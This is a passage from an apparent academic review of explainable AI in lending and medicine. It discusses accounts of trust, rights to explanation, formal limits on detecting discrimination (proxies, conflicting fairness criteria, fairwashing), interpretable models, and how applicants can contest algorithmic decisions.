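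They conclude that designers should aim for trustworthiness first. The practical reason is that designers have much more control over whether a system works than over people's attitudes, which also depend on advertising, earlier experiences and what their friends think. The moral reason is that an untrustworthy system will either go unused or mislead people who trust it by mistake. A court, for example, is better off with a fair system that the judge distrusts than with a racist one the judge admires. Trust based on good performance is also likely to last longer, because the system will disappoint people less often.

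*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a psychology review by Everett, Claessens and colleagues, also distinguishes trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* draws the same distinction for medicine and classifies the ways people's trust or mistrust can fail to match what a system deserves.

Kästner and colleagues still find a role for explanation. On their definition, a system is trustworthy to a person only if she would be justified in believing that it works properly, and an accurate explanation can help justify that belief. They present this as a claim about what justifies a belief. Experiments in which explanations fail to raise people's trust do not refute it, because a person can be given an excellent reason to believe something and still not believe it.

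The argument shows that explanations can contribute to trustworthiness, but not that trustworthiness requires them. Kästner and colleagues take justification to depend on reasons available to the person herself. The patient's reasons could be the classifier's test results for people with her skin tone. Somebody would have to tell her about them, because reliability she doesn't know about would not be enough on this view. But the hospital can do that without explaining the classifier.

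### Trust as dependence on goodwill or commitment

Many philosophers would say that everything so far concerns reliance, not trust. In Annette Baier's influential account, to trust someone is to rely on their goodwill towards you. Katherine Hawley instead holds that you trust someone when you believe they have a commitment and rely on them to keep it.

On either account, a model seems to be the wrong sort of thing to trust. Ryan (2020) argues this in *In AI We Trust* by distinguishing betrayal from disappointment. People are disappointed when a lift breaks down but feel betrayed when a friend reveals a secret. Ryan also discusses a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. His staff can rely on him but have no reason to trust him, even though he treats them as well as an employer who respects them would.

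Ryan compares three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trusting someone means predicting that they will do something. AI can meet this condition, but Ryan regards such prediction as mere reliance. On the affective account, the trusted party must be moved by your counting on them, but AI has no feelings. On the normative account, it must be appropriate to blame the trusted party when things go wrong, but AI can't be held responsible. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* also concludes that AI in medicine can be reliable but not trustworthy.

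If this is right, explaining the classifier or the scoring model cannot justify trust in it, because an explanation cannot reveal goodwill or commitment that isn't there. An explanation could still help people decide whether to rely on the system, but it would have no priority over test results as evidence. Ryan's practical worry is that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the companies that make and use it. If a self-driving car crashes because of a software fault, the manufacturer should not be able to say that the car made its own decision.

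Jacovi and colleagues take the idea of trust with commitment from Hawley, and the language of contracts from Tallant, who developed Hawley's account. They apply both to models, which do not make commitments. But they add that the term "contract" implies that the developer is obliged to carry out the agreement. So even in their account, people make the kind of commitment that Ryan requires.

Zanotti and colleagues accept that AI has no motives or obligations but want to keep the notion of trustworthy AI. They think that people who speak only of reliability will overlook fairness, respect for autonomy and transparency. They propose that trust in people and trust in AI are separate notions with a common core, since both involve vulnerability and require reliability plus something else. If a colleague holds a rickety ladder while you climb it, the extra element might be her moral obligation not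 to let you fall. For AI, it consists of the values and ethical constraints that people build into the system and its use.

They include reasonable transparency among these constraints, so on their account trustworthiness does call for some explanation. But this comes close to assuming what needs to be proved. Ferrario and Loi make this point about contracts, saying it would be question-begging to argue that explainability contributes to trustworthiness because a contract requires it. Zanotti and colleagues also allow a substitute for transparency, calling for constant assessment of systems that can hardly be made transparent. Ryan could ask for reliable, fair and accountable AI without using the word "trust".

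### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, agrees that some trust involves goodwill but describes another kind that people can place in objects. A climber who trusts her rope puts worries about it out of her mind. Someone who trusts an online calendar goes to the appointments it lists without asking whether they are right. A loan officer could trust a scoring model in this way.

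*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* uses this account to argue that explanation and trust conflict. An explanation improves decisions only if the decision-maker examines it critically, but trusting the model means not questioning it. Suppose the model marks an applicant down for having no credit history because it cannot read the record of a loan she repaid abroad. The feature attribution gives the officer a chance to notice the error, but an officer who trusts the model will not be looking for one.

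One proposed solution is to divide questioning and trusting between different people, so the bank's auditor could question the model while the officer trusts it. Explanations may also help people trace what went wrong after a serious failure, even if nobody had read them before.

The conflict is less severe if the two attitudes come at different times. The climber can inspect her rope on the ground and stop thinking about it on the rock face. Similarly, the officer could learn during training how the model works and what it handles badly, then follow it without question in ordinary cases. This works for a global explanation given beforehand, but not for a local explanation attached to every decision, which serves no purpose unless the officer keeps reading it.

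### Trust as doing without monitoring

Ferrario and Loi build on the related idea that trusting someone means relying on them with little or no checking. They are interested in cases where a person relies on a system without monitoring it because she believes, for good reasons, that it is trustworthy. On their account, explainability fosters trust in a system if and only if it meets these conditions:

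1. Explainability helps to justify the person's belief that the system is trustworthy.
2. It is also part of what makes the system trustworthy and part of what causes the person to believe that it is.
3. Because of this belief, the person monitors the system less than she would have done without the explanation.

Ferrario and Loi illustrate the possibilities with four physicians who use a medical AI system. The first has used it many times, knows its typical errors and rarely checks it. The second has good reason to think it useful but still checks its results. The third skips checking because colleagues praised the system or because it is easy to use. The fourth started the job a few days ago, has no view about the system and checks everything. Only the first has the kind of trust Ferrario and Loi mean.

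They doubt that explanations can produce such trust in a user. Testing is how we learn how often a system is right, and an explainable model tested on a little data deserves at least as much checking as an opaque one that has succeeded in many more, and more varied, cases. Moreover, a physician who uses an explanation to see whether a diagnosis makes sense is monitoring the system, so if trust means less monitoring, she is not trusting it more by doing so.

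Ferrario and Loi accept that explanations help developers find and fix errors, which makes the system more reliable, but they deny that this helps the argument. Once the system has been improved, tests of the new version justify the physician's trust, regardless of how the developers found the errors.

Ferrario and Loi's conclusion depends partly on defining trust by the absence of monitoring. The claim that explanations cannot justify less checking also seems too strong. In the earlier example, the officer who learned that the model was usually right about salaried applicants could reasonably check fewer of those cases. Ferrario and Loi could answer that separate error rates for each type of applicant would justify this better, and they would be right where the bank has those figures.

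Ferrario and Loi give explanation a larger role in patients' trust than in physicians' trust. A patient usually depends on a physician who uses a classifier, rather than on the classifier alone, and they treat the two together as what the patient trusts. Suppose a dermatologist disagrees with the classifier about a lesion but hesitates to overrule it because she knows it is more accurate on average. She then sees on a map that the parts of the photograph that most influenced the result lie far from the lesion. She follows her own judgement, and the explanation has probably prevented a mistake.

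Oddly, this means the public can trust AI in medicine only if it can trust physicians not to trust AI completely. It also brings back a kind of explanation that the patient never receives but benefits from because her physician understands it. The loan applicant would benefit in the same way if the officer noticed the unread foreign loan.

Whether explanations make physicians and classifiers more reliable together is an empirical question. A dermatologist might also overrule a correct result because the map looked strange to her. In the hotel review experiment that Buijsman (2026) cites, people advised by an accurate system did no better than people working alone. Ferrario and Loi want researchers to measure the accuracy of the combined decisions. Until there are enough data on particular physicians, they regard explainability as a meaningful stand-in for evidence of reliability. This is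 a weaker reason for requiring explainability than proof that it works, and better data could remove that reason.

### Trust after consent

In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Kim and Routledge use trust to argue that people whose data a company processes should have a right to an explanation. Companies normally ask these people for consent, which is meaningful only if the company has told them what they are agreeing to. With machine learning, the company often cannot say in advance which data will matter or what it will infer from them. Kim and Routledge draw on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argued that fully informed consent is unattainable in medicine too.

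1. Where a company's uses of data are unpredictable, consent is incomplete unless the company also gives people some assurance that they can trust it.
2. A company's readiness to explain itself afterwards is unique in helping to give this assurance.
3. So a right to explanation after the event uniquely helps to complete the consent.

Like making a promise, asking for consent invites people to trust the company to follow the rules, and it makes the company answerable to them if it does not.

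The argument supports two rights. One is a right to a remedial explanation, held by people whom a decision has harmed or wronged. Kim and Routledge discuss a couple who applied for the Apple Card, a credit card that Apple developed with Goldman Sachs. The husband received a credit limit twenty times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. Customer service blamed the algorithm. To put such a case right, somebody has to establish what happened and who is responsible. Kim and Routledge add that a genuine apology includes an explanation, so money alone would not be a full remedy.

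The other right is to an updating explanation of how the company has been using a person's data, even if she has suffered no harm. Similarly, if a patient agreed to have tissue removed and researchers later want to study it, the patient should be told about the new use and be able to refuse. Trust ought to change with the evidence, but a customer who hears nothing after signing up has no new evidence and may not even find out that the company has wronged her.

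For a simple model, Kim and Routledge show what these explanations could contain. Let the score be a weighted sum:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + …

Each x is a fact about the applicant, measured on a common scale where the average applicant is at 0, and each β is its weight in the model. A global explanation lists the largest weights, and a local one lists the largest products of weight and value. Suppose income has a weight of 6 and length of credit history a weight of 3, and the applicant's values are 0.2 for income and −2 for credit history. Income matters most in general, but it adds only 1.2 points to her score, while her short credit history takes off 6. Kim and Routledge acknowledge that many models, including neural networks, do not simply add up weighted values, and that researchers do not yet agree on what makes a good explanation of such models.

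Kim and Routledge's argument covers some people whom Vredenburgh's does not. Someone who applies for a loan to buy a jet ski has no claim based on fairness in a non-voluntary institution, but she may well have consented to the use of her data. But a tax office does not ask for consent, and Kim and Routledge accept that the right to an explanation loses much of its basis where consent is unnecessary. European law also lets a bank make automated decisions without consent when a contract requires them.

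Premise 2 is the weakest part of the argument. Kim and Routledge describe readiness to explain as a fitting sign of commitment but "perhaps not exhaustive", which is hard to reconcile with calling it unique. Regular reports from an independent auditor, or a right to withdraw one's data, might also assure people that they can trust a company. Kim and Routledge also suggest giving a right to explanation to a trusted third party such as the government, and compare this with the American regulator's approval of medicines, which reassures patients without telling them how a drug works.

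Their case for remedial explanation is stronger, because the wife in the Apple Card example cannot tell what she should be compensated for until somebody finds out why her limit was so low. They do not expect explanations to make a company trustworthy when surveillance and manipulating customers are central to its business, and hope only that explanations will help people see this and trust the company less.

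### The organisation as the object of trust

Ryan allows that people can trust the company behind a system, or at least the individuals who work there. For example, a user of the auction site eBay relies on its software to process a payment and trusts the company to deal with fraud. Ryan denies that the software becomes trustworthy by belonging to the same network as the company. Kim and Routledge also treat the company as the trusted party, and compare the people whose data it holds with shareholders. Shareholders cannot run the business themselves, so the law entitles them to regular information about what the managers do with their money.

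If the applicant is trusting the bank, she needs evidence that it has made suitable commitments and can keep them. The bank could tell her what it promises applicants, who is responsible for the model, how often somebody tests it and what happens when a decision is wrong. Most of this information concerns people and procedures. A feature attribution would be a small part of it, and on its own would reveal little about the bank's intentions.

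The bank still has to know enough about its model to keep its promises. If it promises not to hold ethnicity against anyone, it has to find out whether postcodes act as a proxy for ethnicity, which it may be able to do by testing the model from outside. If it then keeps the postcode as an input, it owes the applicant its reasons, because those reasons bear directly on whether it takes the promise seriously. Here she needs a justification of the bank's policy, much as in Vredenburgh's argument.

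Such evidence is weaker when an organisation is forced to provide it. In her Reith Lectures of 2002, O'Neill warned against trying to rebuild public trust through ever tighter control, which Ferrario and Loi take to express a lack of trust. A bank that explains its refusals only because regulators would otherwise fine it resembles the employer who behaves well for fear of sanctions. Its letters are evidence that it complies with the law, but they are little evidence of its goodwill. That may be enough for many applicants, since they have less need to trust the bank if they can rely on the law to make it answer them.

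## Formal analysis of whether explanations can reveal discrimination

Suppose the bank gives every refused applicant an accurate explanation. Could anyone tell from these explanations that the bank was discriminating? Researchers can answer part of this question with logic and arithmetic, without studying a real bank.

*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 175 articles and found seven recurrent claims about what explainable AI does for fairness. The table gives the survey's main objection to each claim.

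| Claim: explainable AI... | Main caveat |
|---|---|
| helps to achieve fairness, of no particular kind | People mean conflicting things by fairness. Outcome rates can establish some kinds without any explanation, and a transparent model can still be unfair. |
| lets people report whether a model is fair by a formal measure | A model can give a protected trait no weight and still produce very unequal results. |
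| lets people find the source of unfairness | The analysis relies on a view of what counts as discrimination, which researchers often leave unstated. |
| lets people reduce unfairness | Removing a trait's influence can do harm where the same facts predict different results for different groups. |
| informs people's judgement of whether a system is fair | Whoever provides the explanation can choose a misleading one. |
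| makes people see a system as fairer | People may come to see an unfair system as fair. |
| lets people apply their own ideas of fairness | Common methods mostly show whether a model uses protected traits, which is a poor guide to whether its results are fair. |

The last three claims depend largely on how people react to explanations, which has to be studied by experiment, while the others depend more on what information an explanation contains. Deck and colleagues accept that explanations may help with some kinds of fairness, but they want anyone who claims this to specify the explanation method, the kind of fairness, how the method promotes it, and who benefits.

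### A proxy for ethnicity

Suppose 500 applicants belong to ethnic group A and 500 to group B. The bank's model does not use ethnicity. It refuses everyone from one postcode and approves everyone else. Of the applicants from that postcode, 400 belong to group A and 100 to group B. The bank therefore refuses 80 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B.

A feature attribution for any of these refusals would accurately give the postcode all the weight and ethnicity none, because ethnicity was never an input. A counterfactual test that changed only the applicant's ethnicity would also leave the result unchanged. An auditor who took either finding as proof of fairness would pass a model that refuses one group four times as often as the other, even though comparing the refusal rates would immediately show the gap.

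An explanation is more useful for finding the cause of a disparity. Refusal rates of 80 and 20 per cent for the two groups could result from the postcode, from differences in income or from a fault in the data, and the bank needs to know which before it can fix the problem. A global explanation would point to the postcode. The bank would still need figures on where the two groups live to understand why the postcode has this effect.

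Even the zero weight for ethnicity depends on the method. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, point out that SHAP scores depend on how the calculation treats correlated inputs. Suppose a member of group A is refused, and the program that computes the scores has a record of both ethnicity and postcode. The average refusal rate is 50 per cent and this applicant's result is 100 per cent refusal, so the scores have to account for a difference of 50 points.

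- If the calculation treats ethnicity and postcode as unrelated, learning the applicant's ethnicity does not change the expected result. The postcode gets all 50 points.
- If the calculation uses the actual pattern of residence, learning that the applicant belongs to group A raises the expected refusal rate from 50 to 80 per cent. SHAP averages over the two orders in which it can add the inputs. Ethnicity adds 30 points when it comes first and none when it comes second, so it gets 15. The postcode gets the other 35.

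Both calculations are correct, but an auditor who looked only at the score for ethnicity would get opposite impressions of the same model.

The reverse inference, from a model's use of a protected trait to its unfairness, also fails, because using the trait can make a model fairer. Deck and colleagues give the example of a college that predicts students' success from a standardised test. Some students can afford to prepare for the test and sit it several times, so the same score may mean different things in different groups. A model that takes group membership into account can correct for this. An attribution would then show the model relying on a protected trait, even though ignoring the trait would be worse for the students who could afford only one attempt.

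Outcome statistics can also miss unfairness. Suppose the bank judges women by their income and men by their credit history, and approves 60 per cent of each. The approval rates are equal, but a woman with a modest income and an excellent credit history could fairly complain. Popoola and Sheppard call this procedural bias, meaning that a model's decision process depends on the group a person belongs to. An accurate explanation of the model would reveal it, and so would rerunning the same applications with the applicant's sex changed.

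### Why fairness criteria conflict

An auditor who calculates outcome statistics still has to decide which of them should be equal across groups. Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that some of the most popular choices are incompatible whenever groups differ in how often the predicted event happens. The analysis concerned COMPAS, an American tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, but the result also applies to loans.

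Suppose the bank's model flags some applicants as high risk and the bank refuses them. Four quantities describe how well the model does for a group:

- the base rate (p) is the share of the group who would default;
- the precision (PPV) is the share of flagged applicants who would default;
- the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of would-be defaulters whom the model fails to flag;
- the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who would repay but whom the model flags anyway.

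Now suppose the model has a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 for both groups, but the base rate is 50 per cent in group A and 30 per cent in group B. If each group has 1,000 applicants, these figures determine how many in each group the model classifies correctly and incorrectly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 300 |
| Would repay | 500 | 700 |
| Correctly flagged (60% of those who would default) | 300 | 180 |
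| Wrongly flagged (two for every three correct flags) | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = about 17% |

A reliable borrower in group A is more than twice as likely to be turned away as one in group B, even though a flag is equally accurate in both groups.

The general equation follows from the same steps. The correctly flagged applicants make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrongly flagged ones. Dividing the wrongly flagged by the share who would repay, 1 − p, gives

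FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, except in extreme cases such as a model that never flags anyone wrongly.

The bank could equalise the error rates instead, but it would lose equal precision. If it raised group B's false positive rate to 40 per cent and kept the false negative rate at 40 per cent, it would correctly flag 180 people in that group and wrongly flag 280. A flag would then be right 60 per cent of the time in group A and only 39 per cent in group B.

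No explanation of the model can resolve this, because the equation holds however the model works. Someone at the bank or in government has to decide whether it matters more that a flag means the same thing for everyone or that reliable borrowers in both groups run the same risk of refusal. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". A reliable borrower in group A can reasonably ask why the bank chose a standard under which it refuses people like her more often. The bank owes her a justification of that choice, which an account of how the model weighed her income and debts would not provide.

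### How explanations can hide bias

The explanations discussed so far have been honest, but a company can also use explanations to make an unfair system look fair, which is called fairwashing. This is possible because most explanations of complex models leave a lot out, and a company usually has several to choose from.

A company can do this without saying anything false. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000, whom a lender has refused. Two of the changes that would have got her the loan are:

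- being a man and earning €28,000;
- earning €26,000, having a permanent job and being 31.

If the lender's policy is to give the explanation with the fewest changes to the application, it must give the one that mentions her sex. If its policy is to give the explanation with the smallest overall distance between the real and altered applications, it must give the other one, which is slightly closer. Both policies are standard, and a lender can look at the results before deciding which policy to announce.

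Hinns and colleagues then examined whether an outside auditor could catch a lender doing this. Even an auditor with full access to the procedure often could not, because explanations already varied so much with technical settings that the selected ones did not stand out on the usual measures of quality. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend standardising the procedure and making it reproducible instead of trying to detect manipulation afterwards.

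They also describe two other techniques from earlier research. In the first, a company explains a complex model with a simpler one that imitates it. Many simple models may imitate it about equally well, so the company can pick one that looks fair. The second exploits the fact that LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial cases, some of which resemble no real person, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of credit history. A company can build a system that discriminates against real applicants but treats these unrealistic cases fairly, and the explanations will then describe the fair treatment.

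Popoola and Sheppard generalise this into a proposition about every explanation method that works only by feeding a model inputs and observing its outputs. They argue that, for any such method, there is a fair model and an unfair one that receive identical explanations, because the unfair model only has to act like the fair one when the auditor queries it. Passing such an audit therefore never guarantees that a model is fair.

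The proposition shows that such deception is possible, but not that it is common. An auditor who can inspect the deployed system, or compare its answers with the bank's records of real decisions, is in a stronger position than the proposition assumes. However, auditors who rely on outcome statistics have a similar problem. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) proves that a company can pass an audit of a limited sample and then deploy a less fair model that agrees with the audited one on that sample. It also proves that larger audits reduce the scope for this without eliminating it.

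### Why data alone cannot settle the matter

Popoola and Sheppard make a separate argument that applies even when nobody is cheating. They call explanations fair if people who are alike in everything relevant to the decision receive the same pattern of explanations regardless of group. They argue that nobody can establish this from observational data (records of what happened) without assumptions about causes. The bank's records list each applicant with only one ethnicity, so they don't show what explanation she would have received with another.

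The postcode example shows why assumptions are needed. If an applicant from group A had belonged to group B and lived at the same address, the bank would have treated her the same way. But if belonging to group B would also have made her as likely to live elsewhere as other members of that group, her chance of refusal would have fallen from 80 to 20 per cent. The records cannot show which comparison is right, because that depends on how ethnicity affects where people live and on the moral question of whether the bank should answer for that effect.

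Deck and colleagues report the more radical objection that imagining the same person with a different sex may not make sense. Some facts that researchers treat as effects of sex may be part of what being a woman or a man means in a given society.

Popoola and Sheppard call the barrier permanent, but a regulator can still state its causal assumptions and test a model under them. People who disagree can then dispute those assumptions. The barrier also gives outcome statistics little advantage over explanations. The auditor needs no causal assumptions to find that the bank refuses 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other, but does need some to say that ethnicity caused the difference.

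### Explanations that are less accurate for some groups

An explanation method can also describe a model more accurately for some people than for others. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022), Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues measured this on four datasets, on incomes, law students' bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They trained models on each dataset, explained the models with four common methods, and checked how often the explanations' predictions agreed with the models'.

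The gaps between groups were largest for LIME's explanations of neural networks. On the income data, the rate of agreement differed by about 21 percentage points between women and men. On the bar exam data, it was about 21 points lower for the worst-served racial group than for students overall. On the other two datasets, the gaps were under 3 points. The group with the worst explanations was not always the minority.

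SHAP produced no gaps when its explanations used all of the model's inputs, but gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues restricted it to fewer. This is a problem for a bank, because an applicant is much more likely to understand an explanation with four inputs than one with forty. Retraining the explanation methods to do better on neglected groups or difficult cases narrowed some gaps without removing them, and made one much wider.

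Unequal accuracy also makes explanations unreliable as evidence of discrimination. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that an explanation misstates the difference between two groups' approval rates by exactly the difference between its average errors for the two groups. Suppose the bank's model approves 60 per cent of both women and men. If the simple model that explains it approves 60 per cent of men but only 50 per cent of women, it will show a 10-point gap that does not exist. Errors in the other direction could hide a real gap of the same size.

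### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should avoid these problems by using models that people can understand directly. If an explanation matched a complex model perfectly, the bank could use the explanation instead. A less accurate explanation, like the simpler rules that Vredenburgh suggests, is wrong about some people. It may also predict the model's results well but give the wrong reasons for them. For example, because criminal history is correlated with race, an explanation might give race as the reason for a black person's predicted arrest when the model uses only age and criminal history.

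Rudin's alternative is a model short enough to print. One such model, which a program derived from Florida data, predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of these is true:

- the person is male and aged 18 to 20;
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences;
- the person has more than three prior offences.

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that it is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Anyone can see that the model treats young men differently from young women and can argue about whether it should.

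Rudin rejects the usual objection that simple models are less accurate, calling it a myth for data such as income and age, where each input already means something. She reports never having found a high-stakes problem that required a model nobody could understand. In a project on failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different methods on a fixed dataset varied by at most 1 per cent. Understanding the models helped the researchers correct the data, which improved the predictions much more than changing the method did. *Falling Trees* (2026) cites later proofs that competitive simple models exist for noisy data in tables, the kind most lenders have.

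Rudin proposes a rule that nobody may deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version would make organisations report how well interpretable models perform on the same task. The stronger rule would not settle the bank's earlier choice, since the opaque model performed better than the simple one, but the weaker rule would at least have made the bank look for a better simple model.

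Interpretable models avoid much of the fairwashing problem. If the bank publishes the model it actually uses, there is no separate explanation that it could manipulate or that could be less accurate for women than for men. However, *No silver bullet*, a reply to this line of argument, objects that "interpretable" has no rigorous definition. Banks may also use such models for only some cases. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that decide some cases by simple rules and send the rest to an opaque model. It finds that these systems can send some demographic groups to the opaque model much more often than others, and that limiting this difference during training reduces it considerably with little loss of accuracy.

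Proxies remain a problem even with a fully interpretable model. The model in the postcode example is a single rule that anyone can read, but it does not mention ethnicity, so a reader needs the refusal rates to see how differently it affects the two groups. The conflict between fairness criteria also remains, because Chouldechova's equation applies to both simple and complex models.

*Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan 2018) proves in a formal model that simplifying a prediction rule turns a group's disadvantage into bias against that group. Suppose, for example, that repayment depends only on income and savings, and that members of group A have less in savings, on average, than members of group B with the same income. Adding group membership to a model that uses both income and savings does not improve its predictions. But if the bank drops savings to simplify the model,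 group membership helps predict repayment because it is correlated with savings. A model that uses group membership will then give lower scores to everyone in group A, including people with plenty of savings.

The bank also has to choose among interpretable models. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) notes that equally accurate models can differ significantly in fairness. The bank may therefore be able to find a model that refuses fewer reliable borrowers from group A without making worse predictions. It also cannot defend its model just by showing that it is accurate and easy to read, because a fairer model might have been just as accurate and readable.

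## Formal analysis of whether explanations can show a decision was wrong

An auditor looking for discrimination can compare thousands of decisions, but an applicant refused by a bank knows only her own. If she believes the bank made a mistake, she needs to show why it should reverse the refusal. Whether an explanation can help her do so depends on what is wrong with the decision.

### Recourse and contestability

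Huang and Grote describe recourse, which would get the applicant a loan next time, as forward-looking and cooperative, because she assumes that the model is sound and the bank's advice is honest. Contesting the refusal is backward-looking and adversarial, because she suspects an error that the bank may prefer she doesn't find.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish recourse from a challenge by what each changes. Good recourse changes both the decision and the fact the bank is trying to predict. If the applicant pays off her credit card, she becomes a safer borrower and the bank approves her. A successful challenge changes only the decision, since she would have repaid all along.

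Advice on recourse has to mention things a person can change, such as her debts, but grounds for challenging a decision often involve things she cannot change, such as her age or sex. Huang and Grote conclude that nobody should expect a single counterfactual explanation to serve both purposes.

### The original case for counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) were more hopeful in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better one in future. A neural network may have more than ten million parameters, but a person can learn from a single counterfactual which fact mattered. They proposed that organisations give such explanations on request for any decision, good or bad, whether or not a human took part.

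Their argument about contesting decisions starts from Article 16 of the GDPR, which lets people correct inaccurate data about themselves. As they read the law, the organisation does not have to disclose which data affected the decision, so a person might have to check tens of thousands of items for errors. A counterfactual narrows the search by identifying some of the data that affected the decision.

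Sometimes an explanation makes an error easy to detect. Suppose the bank's file gives the applicant's income as €28,000, though she earns €38,000. The bank writes that it would have approved the loan at €34,000. She already earns more than that, so she knows the file is wrong and can prove it with a payslip. The bank still has to rerun her application, because a model that approves her at €34,000 might conceivably refuse her at €38,000.

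Suppose she really does earn €28,000, and the error is a default recorded against her that belongs to someone else with the same name. The bank sends the same letter, which is true because an income of €34,000 would have outweighed the default. But the letter doesn't mention a default, so she concludes that she earns too little and may spend two years looking for a better-paid job.

Huang and Grote discuss a similar case, in which a bank refuses a mortgage because of an error in the applicant's debt-to-income ratio. Such errors tend to be random, so no rule for choosing counterfactuals will reliably find them. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several varied counterfactuals, which improves the odds of revealing an error. Huang and Grote suggest a simpler remedy, in which the bank shows applicants their records and asks whether they are correct. That would catch both the wrong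 income and the wrong default without explaining anything about the model.

### What counts as a wrong decision

Freiesleben and colleagues define three decisions that a bank might make about the same person.

- The normatively correct decision matches the true outcome. The bank lends to her if she will in fact repay.
- The epistemically correct decision applies the bank's threshold to the true probability of repayment, given her true features. If x stands for those features and p(x) for the probability, the bank lends if p(x) is at least 0.8.
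- The actual decision applies the threshold to the model's estimate, given the features in the bank's file. The bank lends if the estimate, p̂(x̃), is at least 0.8. The hat marks an estimate and the tilde marks recorded data, either of which may be wrong.

Normative and epistemic correctness often differ. If 100 applicants each had a true 74 per cent chance of repaying, a bank that knew this exactly would refuse them all, and every refusal would be epistemically correct. But 74 of them would have repaid, so 74 refusals would be normatively incorrect, and nobody could tell beforehand which ones.

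"Normative" here refers to the bank's own aims, so a decision can be correct in all these senses and still be unjust. Freiesleben and colleagues leave out objections to the 80 per cent rule or to the use of postcodes because they think most disputes never reach a court and a bank is more likely to listen to an argument based on its own principles.

They then rank the grounds for challenging a decision, with the strongest at the top.

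| Level | What the applicant can establish | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The bank is wrong about whether she will repay | Overruling evidence that the bank neglected |
| Epistemic contestability | The bank is wrong about what her true features warrant | Incorrect feature values; equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestability | The model gives a wrong decision in some case close to hers | A counterfactual or an Anchors explanation, with a sound intuition |
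| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off in some case close to hers | A LIME explanation, with a sound intuition |

### Why common explanations only show an error nearby

An explanation can reveal a mistake only to someone with an idea of what the right answer would look like. Freiesleben and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that people have such ideas, in the form of rules of thumb, and that these rules are sound.

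One rule is that very similar people should get the same decision. A search for counterfactuals in a model trained on a German dataset of 1,000 borrowers found a case that broke this rule. The model refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. (It was a poor model, right in about 68 per cent of test cases, when approving everybody would have been right in about 70 per cent.) Either the model should have approved the smaller loan or it should have refused the larger one. The counterfactual cannot show which, so the refusal may have been right.

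They also construct a case where this happens. The threshold is 50 per cent, and the applicant's true chance of repaying is 20 per cent. The model refuses her but would approve a nearly identical person whose true chance is 25 per cent. She is right that the two should get the same decision, but the correct decision for both is a refusal.

Another rule is that a change for the worse should never help an applicant. LIME gave the size of the German applicant's loan a positive weight, which implies that asking for more money made her more likely to repay. If LIME's simple model is accurate enough near her case, this proves that some of the estimated chances of repayment there are wrong, but not that any decision is. For example, the estimate might rise from 60 to 62 per cent as the loan grows when it should fall from 62 to 60, but a bank that requires 80 per cent would be right to refuse the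 loan in either case.

The last rule is that certain facts are enough to justify a decision. Anchors, a method related to LIME, finds conditions that are nearly always enough to produce the model's result in similar cases. For a refused applicant, these might be a low current account balance and a loan of more than 31 months. Some borrowers who meet these conditions also have good savings. Someone who believes that good savings are enough to justify approval must conclude that the model is wrong about some of these borrowers, though perhaps not about the applicant. If a sound rule of this kind covered the applicant herself, her refusal would be wrong, but she could show this from the rule and her own file, without the Anchors explanation.

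In practice, the rules are often unsound. A bank may lawfully lend to an 18-year-old and refuse a nearly identical 17-year-old applicant, and very high incomes sometimes come from unstable self-employment.

Nearly every model makes some mistakes, so evidence of an error in a similar case is a poor reason to overturn a refusal, though it may be a good reason to review it. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to reverse a decision. They count a decision as contestable if the applicant can meet the lower standard, as the German applicant can.

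### Equally good models that disagree

A developer makes many choices when building a model, such as which records to train on or which random numbers to start from. Different choices would have produced models that are about as accurate overall but wrong about different people.

Suppose the developer trains 100 such models, and 60 would refuse the applicant while 40 would approve her. If approval is correct, 60 of the models are wrong about her, and if refusal is correct, 40 are. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, in general, the chance of error is at least the smaller of the two shares. Their proof assumes that the applicant's data are accurate and that the bank has no good reason to think its own model better than the others.

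They count such disagreement as evidence that can warrant reversal, but it seems too weak for that. The guaranteed chance of error can never exceed 50 per cent, and here the bank can reply that most of the models agreed with it. The disagreement does show that the refusal depended heavily on chance, which is a good reason for a person to decide the case afresh.

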